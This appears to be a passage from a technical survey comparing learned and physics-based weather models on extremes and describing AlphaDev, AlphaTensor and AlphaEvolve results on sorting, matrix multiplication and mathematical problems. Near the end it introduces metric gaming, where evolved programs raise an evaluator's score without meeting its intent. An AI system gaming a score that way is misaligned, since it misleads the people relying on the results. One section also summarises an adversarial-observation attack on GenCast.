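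Newer learned models produce ensembles, and many are trained on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better. An ensemble's CRPS is the average distance between its members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of members. If a town is equally likely to get winds of 100 km/h or 20 km/h, and half the members forecast each speed, the first term is 40 for either outcome and the second is 20, so the score is 20. An ensemble whose members all forecast 60 km/h scores 40, and one whose members all forecast 100 km/h scores 40 on average. The expected score is therefore lowest when half the members forecast the full storm.

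This score treats each town separately, so it would not change if half of the ensemble members put storms in both towns and the other half put them in neither. Alet and colleagues address this by randomly varying the network's weights instead of adding noise at each grid point, so that one random change affects the whole map. GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, uses diffusion to generate complete weather maps.

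### Results on ordinary weather

Learned models generally forecast average weather more accurately than physics-based models. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three learned models with the physics-based model HRES over land in 2020. GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times, but Pangu-Weather did not. All three forecast wind speed more accurately than HRES at nearly all lead times.

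Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts of land temperatures in 2022. Three days ahead, the operational version of GenCast had a CRPS 17% lower than the IFS ensemble's, and its successor, WeatherNext 2, had a CRPS 25% lower. Forecasting centres seldom use raw model output, so the researchers also tested a simple statistical correction that adjusts the mean and spread of the IFS ensemble using its past errors. The correction lowered the IFS ensemble's CRPS by 14%. Much of the learned models' advantage in this test may therefore come from avoiding systematic errors that a centre can also correct afterwards.

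WeatherNext Cyclones beat the IFS ensemble on 99.2% of combinations of variable, altitude and lead time up to 15 days, according to its developers. At five days, its advantage was equivalent to about 27 hours of lead time. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that a version of AIFS extended to ocean waves cut the error in wave height by about 10% compared with ECMWF's operational wave model, a gain of roughly one day of lead time.

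### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to test models on weather outside the range of the models' training data. For each grid point and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They collected every case in 2020 that broke one of these records, which gave 162,751 cases of heat, 32,991 of cold and 53,345 of wind.

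On these cases, HRES had smaller errors than all the learned models at almost every lead time. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data, whereas physical laws allow HRES to extrapolate.

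However, a model trained on squared error would understate records even without such a cap. Suppose temperatures follow a bell curve around the seasonal normal, and forecasts have the same spread as the actual temperatures and a correlation of 0.9 with them. Moving every forecast a tenth of the way towards the normal reduces the mean squared error from 0.20 to 0.19 times the variance. But on days four standard deviations above normal, the original forecasts fall short by 0.4 standard deviations on average and the adjusted ones by 0.76. Both shortfalls grow in proportion to the extreme, although the original and adjusted forecasts contain the same information and neither set has a cap. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues make the same objection to the claim that learned models cannot extrapolate in *Beyond the record* (2026).

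Scoring only the records that occurred also ignores false alarms. In the example of the two towns, a forecast of 100 km/h for both would get a perfect score, because only the town that the storm hits is counted. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore added tests that count false alarms, and HRES still did better.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the choice of score matters. Its authors include the first author of the record study. It compared HRES with three learned models in 2022 at lead times from one to ten days. In the table, "missed" is the share of actual records that a model did not forecast, and "false" is the share of the records it forecast that did not occur.

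| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false | Wind: missed | Wind: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 46.9% | 65.1% | 62.3% | 62.1% |
| Pangu-Weather | 81.6% | 49.8% | 95.8% | 76.5% |
| GraphCast | 69.9% | 49.8% | 91.3% | 68.1% |
| Aurora | 73.2% | 29.4% | 90.2% | 36.0% |

HRES missed the fewest heat records but raised the most false alarms. It generally did best when Biegert and colleagues evaluated forecasts only for the records that occurred. They also used a score that can penalise false alarms three times as heavily as misses. On that score, Aurora generally did best and HRES did worst at longer lead times. The right ranking for a user depends on whether a missed heatwave does more harm than a false alarm. For wind, HRES missed fewer records than Pangu-Weather and GraphCast and also raised fewer false alarms, so a tendency to forecast fewer records does not fully explain why those two models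 missed more.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) statistically recalibrated every model before scoring it, which removes the penalty for smoothing. Learned models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including for record-breaking events.

### Ensembles and the choice of reference data

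If the objection about smoothing is right, learned ensembles should do better on records than learned models that give a single forecast. Wessel and colleagues tested this on record heat in 2022 with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record was broken, 0 if not). Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the IFS ensemble by 24% and GenCast by 21%. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. The statistical correction reduced the IFS figure to 9–16%, but partly by forecasting records too often.

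Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with the IFS ensemble, including at temperatures well beyond the old records. They used a version of CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond a threshold. With the old heat record as the threshold, the learned ensembles scored 18–34% better than the IFS ensemble two days ahead. With a threshold two standard deviations higher, they scored 55–62% better. The standard deviation is that of the month's hottest temperature from year to year.

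The larger margins are weaker evidence than they look, because only 28 cases passed the higher threshold and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. The IFS ensemble also forecast such cases about eight times too often. For records of any size, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain came from cases where no record was broken, so the gain came mainly from fewer false alarms. Almost all results for cold favoured the learned ensembles, but results for wind were mixed. GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse than the IFS ensemble on wind records two days ahead.

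All these comparisons treat some dataset as the true weather, and the datasets differ on extremes. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted about 623,000 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 796,000 in ECMWF's operational analysis, but only 317,000 appeared in both. GenCast and WeatherNext 2 clearly beat the IFS ensemble when judged against the operational analysis. When judged against ERA5, their advantage on records was inconsistent, and the IFS ensemble sometimes had the better Brier score. The learned models also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, by 7–10% at a lead time of three days and 16–19% at three and a half days. Even so, about half of the heat records at the stations were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles.

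The choice of reference data also affected the original dispute over whether learned models can extrapolate. Van Velthoven and colleagues rescored forecasts from 2020. For record heat and cold, the learned models had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES did best when scored against the operational analysis. For record wind speeds, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. The evidence that learned models cannot extrapolate is therefore weak for temperature, but learned models that produce a single forecast seem to have a real weakness in strong winds.

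### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

A local record is an imperfect test of extrapolation, because the model may have seen similar weather elsewhere. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, instead controlled what a model had seen. They trained a learned model, FourCastNet, on five versions of ERA5, with five training runs for each:

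- One version contained all the data from 1979 to 2015.
- Another left out every sample with sea-level pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5.
- A control version left out a quarter of the data at random but kept the strong cyclones.
- The remaining two left out strong cyclones only in the North Atlantic or only in the Western Pacific.

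Sun and colleagues then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose central pressures fell below 970 hPa. The models trained on all the data and on the control version forecast the intensification fairly well, though their storms were somewhat too weak. In the models trained without strong cyclones, forecast pressures barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken.

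All the models used the same training score, so it cannot explain this difference. The control also rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather, so a standard test would not have revealed the fault.

Removing strong cyclones from only one ocean basin harmed the forecasts less. The models still forecast intensification there, and for three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as the models trained on all the data. Storms outside the tropics stayed in the training data throughout and can have equally low pressure, but they did not help the forecasts. They draw their energy from a different process and have a different relationship between wind and pressure. FourCastNet seems to need examples of storms that work in the same way, but these can come from other regions. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues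 mention that GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because the storm resembled past extremes elsewhere.

### Forecasts of recent cyclones

Learned models forecast cyclone tracks very well. In 2023 and 2024, the average track error five days ahead was 230 km for WeatherNext Cyclones, 335 km for GenCast and 370 km for the IFS ensemble. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), an independent evaluation, found that FGN, a related Google DeepMind model, gave better probability forecasts of position than the IFS ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025.

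Learned models may still struggle with unusual storm tracks. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined storms from 2020 to 2024 and found that Pangu-Weather predicted tracks more accurately overall than physics-based models, but less accurately for storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. This result covers only one early learned model, which produces a single forecast rather than an ensemble.

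Chalumeau and colleagues also found that FGN and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds, even though both produce ensembles. Training on an ensemble score therefore does not remove this error. One likely cause is that ERA5, which they were trained on, underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. Alet and colleagues added records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones to the training data of WeatherNext Cyclones. The model then forecast maximum wind speed more accurately than HAFS, a specialised American physics-based model with a much finer grid.

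### Whether the networks follow physical laws

Researchers can test a model's physics by adding an artificial disturbance and watching how it spreads. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023), by Hakim and Masanam, applied four such tests to Pangu-Weather. The tests started from long-term average conditions, which are smoother than any weather in the training data. In the real atmosphere, a local disturbance takes time to affect distant places. Nothing in Pangu-Weather's training enforced this delay, so Hakim and Masanam expected an immediate response around the globe. According to Sun and colleagues, Pangu-Weather could predict the atmosphere's response to disturbances unlike any pattern it had seen, which they cite as evidence that such models learn some dynamics.

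*Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) offers similar evidence. It describes a search for the small disturbances that would most change a cyclone forecast. These disturbances developed in much the same way in the learned model FuXi and in WRF, a physics-based model.

Other tests found violations of physical laws. In a strong cyclone, the inward pressure force nearly balances the outward forces on the circling air:

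g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here V is the wind speed around the centre, r the distance from it, Z the height of a surface of constant pressure, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a term for the Earth's rotation. Sun and colleagues found that this balance held in ERA5 but failed within about 200 km of the centre in FourCastNet's forecasts. It failed even in the models trained on all the data, which still forecast strong storms fairly well, so the missing balance alone cannot explain why the models trained without strong cyclones did so badly.

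Chalumeau and colleagues tested how well FGN and GenCast reproduce the relationship between a cyclone's strongest wind and its lowest pressure. Both models made the winds too weak, but after the researchers adjusted for this, wind and pressure varied together much as they do in ECMWF's analysis. This is notable for FGN because its training score treats each variable separately.

### Looking inside weather models

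Much less is known about how these networks produce their forecasts. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders, described earlier for routing networks, to GraphCast and reports features that correspond to recognisable physical patterns. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) makes a similar claim for another weather model, using a modified autoencoder. A feature that is active wherever there is a cyclone shows that the network represents cyclones, but not how it forecasts their growth. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet applied such methods extensively to weather models. Nobody has described a mechanism that would have predicted, for example, FourCastNet's failure on unseen strong storms.

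### Manipulated observations

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) presents an attack on the learned model GenCast that makes subtle changes to weather observations to produce a false forecast of heavy rain, a hurricane or a heatwave at a chosen place. According to the paper, an attacker has many places to interfere because the observations come from many separate organisations.

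The real atmosphere is sensitive to small differences, so a large change in the forecast after a small change in the input is not always a fault of the model. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used this sensitivity to study possible disasters. Using a differentiable weather model, they made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The altered storm turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and its pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. To show that a model is at fault, one would need to know how the real atmosphere would have developed from the altered state. Adversarial tests of routing or satisfiability don't have this difficulty, because the right answer, or at least a bound on it, follows from the altered problem.

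### How forecasting centres use both kinds of model

ECMWF runs a learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model, the IFS. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), AIFS became operational on 25 February 2025 with the same round-the-clock support as the IFS, and its forecasts arrive earlier because it runs faster. An ensemble version followed in July 2025. *Beyond Resolution* describes the IFS as the "operational backbone" of European forecasting, and regional models rely on it for conditions at the edges of their areas.

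Forecasters' main guidance for cyclones is a consensus, which is an average of several models, sometimes weighted. Alet and colleagues found that adding WeatherNext Cyclones to a weighted consensus improved it substantially. Averaging works well when models make different errors, which is a reason to include a physics-based model even if a learned one is more accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that the three learned models in their record study tended to fail on the same events, possibly because they shared training data.

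Zhang and colleagues recommend continuing to fund and run both kinds of model in parallel. In a KIT press release, their co-author Sebastian Engelke calls physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events. The later ensemble results weaken his claim for extreme heat, but the learned models in those tests still started from ECMWF's analyses.

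## Sorting and matrix multiplication routines found by search

Automated search has found new routines for sorting three, four or five items and new schemes for multiplying small matrices. In the best-known cases, a trained neural network guided the search. People can trust the results without understanding the network, because the programs it helped to find are short enough to prove correct on every possible input before first use.

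### AlphaDev's game of adding instructions

Programs that sort long lists usually split them into pieces and call a short fixed routine whenever a piece has only a few items. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) presented AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that searched for faster versions of these routines.

AlphaDev writes in assembly language, in which each instruction is one elementary processor step, such as copying a number, comparing two numbers, or copying a number only if the last comparison had a certain result. It treats the search as a single-player game that starts with an empty program and adds one instruction per move. After each move, the computer runs the unfinished program on test sequences and compares the output with the correctly sorted sequences. The reward is higher when the output is closer to correct,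 and lower when the program is longer or its measured running time is greater. A neural network proposes instructions and predicts the eventual reward, and a tree search uses its predictions to look ahead. The method extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself.

AlphaDev found a routine that sorts three items in 17 instructions, compared with 18 for the best human version. Its routine for four items tied the human version at 28 instructions, and its routine for five items used 42 instead of 46. The human versions were sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of steps that each compare two items and swap them if they are in the wrong order.

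Mankowitz and colleagues also tried a simpler search that made random changes to a program. It did not find the shortest routines when it started from an empty program, but when it started from a good human-written one, it matched AlphaDev at all three lengths and used less computation. The neural network was therefore important for searching from scratch, but not for improving these three routines.

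### How one instruction disappeared

The standard network for three items first puts the second and third items in order. Call the items A, B and C after this step, so that B ≤ C. The network then compares A with C and moves the larger to the third position. Call the smaller one m. Finally, the network compares m with B and puts the smaller first and the larger in the middle.

The usual code copies m, the smaller of A and C, into the first position before the last comparison, then replaces it with B if necessary. AlphaDev's version skips this copy and leaves A in the first position. If m < B, A stays there; otherwise, B replaces it. The first position then holds the smaller of A and B, which is also the smallest of all three because C is never smaller than B. With 5, 2 and 4, for example, m is 4 and 5 moves to the end. Since 4 is not less than 2, the 2 goes first and the 4 goes in the middle.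 The same shortcut works wherever this pattern occurs in a larger sorting network.

Mishandling equal items can break the routine. Suppose a programmer keeps A when m ≤ B instead of only when m < B. For the input 2, 1, 1, m and B are both 1, so A stays first and the output is 2, 1, 2, which is missing one of the 1s. This faulty version still sorts all six arrangements of three different numbers, because m and B are then never equal, so a test set without ties would not expose the fault.

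### Thirteen tests that cover every input

A routine of this kind only compares and copies items. The inputs 3, 7, 7 and −20, 0, 0 therefore give the same result at every comparison, and the routine moves their items in the same way, so it sorts both or neither. Testing one input for each possible ordering, including ties, is enough to prove the routine correct.

To count the orderings of n items, W(n), choose the k items that tie for smallest and then order the other n − k. Summing over k gives

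W(n) = C(n,1)·W(n − 1) + C(n,2)·W(n − 2) + … + C(n,n)·W(0)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and W(0) = 1. This gives W(1) = 1 and W(2) = 3, and then:

- W(3) = 3·3 + 3·1 + 1 = 13
- W(4) = 4·13 + 6·3 + 4·1 + 1 = 75
- W(5) = 5·75 + 10·13 + 10·3 + 5·1 + 1 = 541

Three integers can be ordered in 13 ways, counting ties, so 13 tests cover all of the roughly 8 × 10^28 combinations of 32-bit values. If a routine passes all 13, no distribution shift or adversarial input can make it give a wrong answer. The exception is the floating-point value "not a number", which is neither smaller than, equal to nor larger than anything. AlphaDev also produced routines that accept any length up to a limit, and for one to five items the same argument requires 1 + 3 + 13 + 75 + 541 = 633 tests. Testing every ordering becomes impractical for longer routines, because 20 items have more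 than 10^21 orderings.

The argument does not apply to every routine AlphaDev found. One decodes integers in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing structured data, about three times faster than the human-written version. Mankowitz and colleagues rewarded AlphaDev for correct answers on 80 inputs that cover common uses. Decoding involves arithmetic on the values themselves, so correct answers on those inputs do not prove that the routine is correct on others.

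### Speed in a real library

Mankowitz and colleagues translated the sorting routines into C++ and submitted them to libc++, the LLVM project's standard C++ library. The maintainers accepted them, making the first change to that part of the library in over a decade. The new code was up to 70% faster on sequences of five items but only about 1.7% faster on sequences of more than 250,000, probably because a long sort spends most of its time outside these routines.

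Mankowitz and colleagues credit these gains partly to the new instruction sequences and partly to the absence of branches, points where a program takes one of two paths. Processors predict which path the program will take and lose time when the prediction is wrong. *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, 2015) had already reported significant speed-ups from using branch-free sorting networks to sort the short pieces in Quicksort, a common method for long lists.

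The gains also depend on the length and order of the list. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) reports that AlphaDev's routines for three to eight items made Quicksort about 1.25 times as fast on 10,000 items in random order, with smaller gains on longer lists. Using only the routines for three to five items made a negligible difference on random lists but made Quicksort 1.5 times as fast on 10,000 already sorted items.

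Program length is a poor guide to speed once a routine has branches. AlphaDev's routines for sorting up to three, four and five items were 36–45% shorter than human-written ones when it minimised length, and 4–6% faster when it minimised measured time instead. Even for the branch-free routine for five items, the library uses a version with 43 instructions instead of 42, because the longer version led to more efficient C++ code.

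### Shorter and faster routines written by hand

Mankowitz and colleagues claimed that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three items, based on a brute-force search through roughly 10^32 programs. Within weeks, Neri published two counterexamples in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023).

One of Neri's two routines has 14 instructions and uses a loop. The other has 15 and no branches. It makes three comparisons, combines the results into one number, and uses that number to look up each item's position in a small table. AlphaDev's search allowed only a subset of the processor's instructions and let a program read and write each memory position only once. If the brute-force search had the same limits, 17 instructions may well be the minimum within them, but the published claim did not mention any limits. Both of Neri's routines only compare and move the items, so 13 tests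 are enough for them too.

Neri also timed a straightforward C++ version, which he thinks someone had very likely written before. It compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's routine, but AlphaDev's took 6–29% longer in six comparisons on different compilers and processors. Speed rankings may vary between machines, unlike proofs of correctness.

### Strassen's seven products

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two of them, one combines each row of the first with each column of the second:

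| | First matrix | Second matrix | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | a, b | e, f | ae + bg, af + bh |
| Bottom row | c, d | g, h | ce + dg, cf + dh |

This takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough:

- p1 = a(f − h)
- p2 = (a + b)h
- p3 = (c + d)e
- p4 = (b − d)(g + h)
- p5 = (a + d)(e + h)
- p6 = d(g − e)
- p7 = (c − a)(e + f)

The top row of the product is p5 + p4 − p2 + p6 and p1 + p2. The bottom row is p3 + p6 and p5 + p7 + p1 − p3.

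Expanding the brackets proves the scheme correct. For the top right entry, p1 + p2 = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh. For the top left entry,

(ae + ah + de + dh) + (bg + bh − dg − dh) − (ah + bh) + (dg − de) = ae + bg

because everything else cancels. The two bottom entries work out in the same way. These are identities, so they hold for all numbers, and no test inputs are necessary.

The expansion never swaps the order of two factors, so the eight letters can also stand for matrices, where order matters. A program can split each large matrix into four blocks, apply the scheme to the blocks, and compute each of the seven block products the same way. The number of multiplications for n × n matrices then grows as n^2.81 instead of n^3.

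### AlphaTensor's game

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) introduced AlphaTensor, another DeepMind system based on AlphaZero. AlphaTensor searches for schemes like Strassen's. It represents matrix multiplication as a tensor, here a three-dimensional table with one cell for each combination of an entry of the first matrix, an entry of the second and an entry of the product. A cell contains 1 if the product of the two input entries is one of the terms summed to give the output entry, and 0 otherwise. For 2 × 2 matrices, the table has 64 cells, and eight contain 1.

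Every product in a scheme corresponds to a simple table of the same size. For example, Strassen uses p1 = af − ah in both the top right and the bottom right entries, so its table has four nonzero cells. Only one of them, af in the top right, belongs in the answer, and the other products have to cancel the remaining three. A scheme is correct when the tables of all its products add up to the table for matrix multiplication. Each move in AlphaTensor's game subtracts one such table, and the aim is to reach zero in the fewest moves possible.

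For 4 × 4 matrices, the table has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells. A computer can prove a scheme of 48 products correct by adding up 48 numbers for each cell and checking that the sum equals the required 0 or 1. This takes a fraction of a second, however long the search took.

### Four-by-four matrices with 49, 48 and 47 products

*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) summarises the progress on 4 × 4 matrices and adds a new result. In AlphaEvolve, which appears in the table, language models revise programs to raise a score.

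| Products | Number system | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | any | the definition of matrix multiplication |
| 49 | any | Strassen's scheme applied twice, 1969 |
| 47 | arithmetic modulo 2 | AlphaTensor, 2022 |
| 48 | complex numbers | AlphaEvolve, 2025 |
| 48 | rational numbers, or any system that allows halving | Dumas and colleagues, 2025 |

The number system determines which terms cancel. Arithmetic modulo 2 has only the numbers 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0, so two unwanted copies of a term disappear. With ordinary numbers they add up to twice the term, so the scheme with 47 products does not work for them, and 49 remained the record.

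AlphaEvolve's scheme works for real numbers but uses the square root of −1 in its intermediate steps. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications, so the scheme as published would save no multiplications on real matrices. Dumas and colleagues removed the complex numbers by a change of coordinates. For any invertible matrices U, V and W, the scheme can be applied to U⁻¹AV and V⁻¹BW instead of A and B. V cancels in the product, leaving U⁻¹ABW, from which AB can be recovered. Because U, V and W are fixed, they change only the coefficients in the scheme's sums, and the number of products stays the same. Dumas and colleagues found a choice of U, V and W that makes every coefficient rational. They did the same for an AlphaEvolve scheme that multiplies a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 matrix with 63 products, down from the earlier record of 66.

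In 2024, Igor Kaporin announced a similar scheme over the complex numbers, which qualifies the claim that AlphaEvolve was first to reach 48 multiplications. He found it with a conventional numerical method, nonlinear least squares. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) reports that later work showed his scheme cannot be rewritten without complex numbers.

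The other result is much older and far simpler, but it applies only when the order of factors doesn't matter. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd used the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

to multiply matrices of ordinary numbers. Each of the 16 output entries needs two products of the bracketed kind, which makes 32. The products x₁x₂ depend only on a row of the first matrix and the products y₁y₂ only on a column of the second, so eight of each are enough for all the entries. The total is 48. But the identity swaps factors, so it fails when the entries are themselves matrices, and a program cannot apply it repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks. The newer schemes don't have this restriction.

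### What is known about why the scheme works

Checking the 4,096 sums proves that the scheme is correct, but it does not show why 48 products are enough or rule out a scheme with 47 products for ordinary numbers.

Dumas and colleagues found that certain changes of coordinates turn AlphaEvolve's scheme into itself, only rearranging its products. Under one group of 32 such symmetries, the 48 products fall into a family of 16 and a family of 32, and the symmetries can generate each family from any one of its products. They used this structure to find their rational version, because they had to remove the complex numbers only from two starting products and four symmetries that generate the group. However, they say the "structural origins" of such symmetry groups "remain unclear".

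Mathematicians know much more about the 2 × 2 case. Every scheme with seven products is Strassen's scheme in different coordinates, and others have since constructed his scheme from its symmetries.

### Rounding errors and extra additions

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round most numbers to about 16 digits. In the 2 × 2 example, let a = 1, b = 0, f = 1 and h = 10^20. The top right entry should be af + bh = 1, which the ordinary method computes correctly. Strassen's method adds p1 and p2 instead. The computer rounds p1 from 1 − 10^20 to −10^20, and p2 is 10^20, so the result is 0.

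Two schemes with the same number of products can differ considerably in such errors. The 2026 paper by Dumas and colleagues searched through changes of coordinates again, this time for a version with smaller errors. For n × n matrices, the bound on the largest error grows as a power of n, and the power depends on how one measures the size of the input matrices:

| Scheme | Inputs measured by largest entry | Inputs measured by root of summed squares |
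|---|---|---|
| Strassen, 7 products | 3.585 | 2.772 |
| Rational scheme of 2025, 48 products | 4.085 | 2.628 |
| Rational scheme of 2026, 48 products | 3.605 | 2.335 |

Lower is better, and only figures in the same column are comparable. Strassen's scheme has the best bound by the first measure, and the new version has the best by the second. The figures are upper bounds, so actual errors may be much smaller. In experiments on random matrices, the new version was almost always the most accurate, and the schemes ranked in the same order as in the second column.

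A count of products also leaves out the additions. Strassen's scheme as written above uses 18 additions and subtractions, so applying it twice to a 4 × 4 matrix takes 198. The first rational scheme with 48 products takes 315 additions, halvings and similar operations. On a 4 × 4 matrix of plain numbers, it uses one fewer multiplication than Strassen's scheme but 117 more other operations.

The trade-off improves when the 16 entries are blocks of s × s numbers. Adding two blocks takes s² operations, while multiplying them ordinarily takes 2s³ − s², so saving one block product outweighs 117 block additions once s exceeds 59. The 2026 paper by Dumas and colleagues gives a version with 230 operations besides the block products, which breaks even at blocks of about 17 × 17. Their more accurate version needs 284. Even on very large blocks, a single use of the scheme saves at most one product in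 49, or about 2% of the arithmetic, and moving the blocks in and out of memory could easily take longer than the time saved. Dumas and colleagues list an efficient implementation as future work, including an order of operations that saves memory and uses the processor's cache well.

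## Programs evolved against an automatic score: mathematics and GPU code

A computer can prove a small matrix multiplication scheme correct by adding up a few thousand numbers. Many problems in automated search have no such complete check, so the evaluator tests only part of what its author wants, and a long search tends to find the gaps in the tests. Metric gaming means raising the score without doing what the author meant it to measure. It occurs in mathematics, where a proof can often show afterwards whether a result is correct, and in GPU code, where people rely on tests.

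### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, found one of the 48-product schemes for 4 × 4 matrices. Its user supplies a simple starting program, some written advice and an evaluator. In each round, a language model rewrites some of the better-scoring programs. The evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the best become the starting material for later rounds. AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines and needs thousands of samples from a language model, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, evolved functions of 10 to 20 lines and used millions of samples.

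*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) illustrates the loop with the problem of packing equal circles into a square with sides of length 1. The program proposes the centres, and from these alone the evaluator computes the largest radius at which no circle overlaps another or leaves the square. This radius is either the shortest distance from a centre to a side or half the shortest distance between two centres, whichever is smaller. For two circles centred at (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75), these values are 0.25 and about 0.35, so the score is 0.25. A new version that moves the centres to (0.29, 0.29) and (0.71, 0.71) scores 0.29, and AlphaEvolve would keep it.

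### Search mode and generalizer mode

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. They used the system in two ways, which differ in how much a person can learn from the winning program.

In search mode, each evolved program is itself a search procedure. It gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and is scored on the best object it finds. One slow, computationally intensive call to a language model can therefore start a less intensive search through millions of candidates. The final object often comes from a chain of specialised programs, each improving on the last. Georgiev and colleagues say that these programs are not easy to interpret. For the problem of spreading points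 over a sphere, many listed special cases for small numbers of points and then ran a long or obscure optimisation. People can still study and check the final object without understanding the program.

In generalizer mode, a program must produce a construction for any size n, and its score is an average over many sizes. One test was an old puzzle about stacking n identical blocks so that the top one reaches as far as possible beyond the edge of a table. AlphaEvolve wrote a short program based on the sum ½(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which is the known optimum. With four blocks the sum is 25/24 of a block's width, so the top block lies entirely beyond the edge. People can read this program and compare it with the proof that the sum is optimal.

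A program from generalizer mode may still fail at sizes the evaluator doesn't test. Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an n × n grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. When n is a perfect square, the answer is n + 2√n − 3, or 2,112 for the competition's 2025 × 2025 grid. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a construction for every n but scored its programs only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal at all of those sizes, but the one they tested on every size was inconsistent at the others.

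### Results on the 67 problems

AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems, improved on it in several cases and fell short in others. The table gives a few examples. Higher numbers are better except in the row on cubes.

| Problem | Best known or optimal | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Unit spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Points on a 64 × 64 grid with no isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 |
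| Side of a cube that holds 11 unit cubes | 2.9121 | 2.8945 |
| Volume of a solid that can pass a corridor with two turns | 1.7699 | at least 1.81 |
| Length of a sequence of +1s and −1s with "discrepancy" 2 | 1,160 | 380 |

Expert help made a large difference. For the sequences in the last row, AlphaEvolve reached a length of about 200 unaided and 380 after a hint about which kind of sequence to try. On another problem, it beat the record only after Georgiev and colleagues gave it code for a known construction.

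Some of the matches are weak evidence of the search's ability. For several classical inequalities, the language model proposed the known answer within one or two rounds, probably because it recognised the problem. Other researchers soon surpassed some of the improvements. For one exponent in the theory of sums and differences of integers, AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound from 1.1447 to 1.1584, and mathematicians then raised it to 1.1731 with methods closer to the original ones. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the system is good at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had found time to look for. They do not recommend it for problems that need a deep new idea.

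A construction also doesn't prove that no better one exists. The 593 spheres show that at least 593 fit, but they don't rule out 594. AlphaEvolve searched for counterexamples to several open conjectures and found none, which is weak evidence that the conjectures are true.

### A construction that went from program to Lean proof

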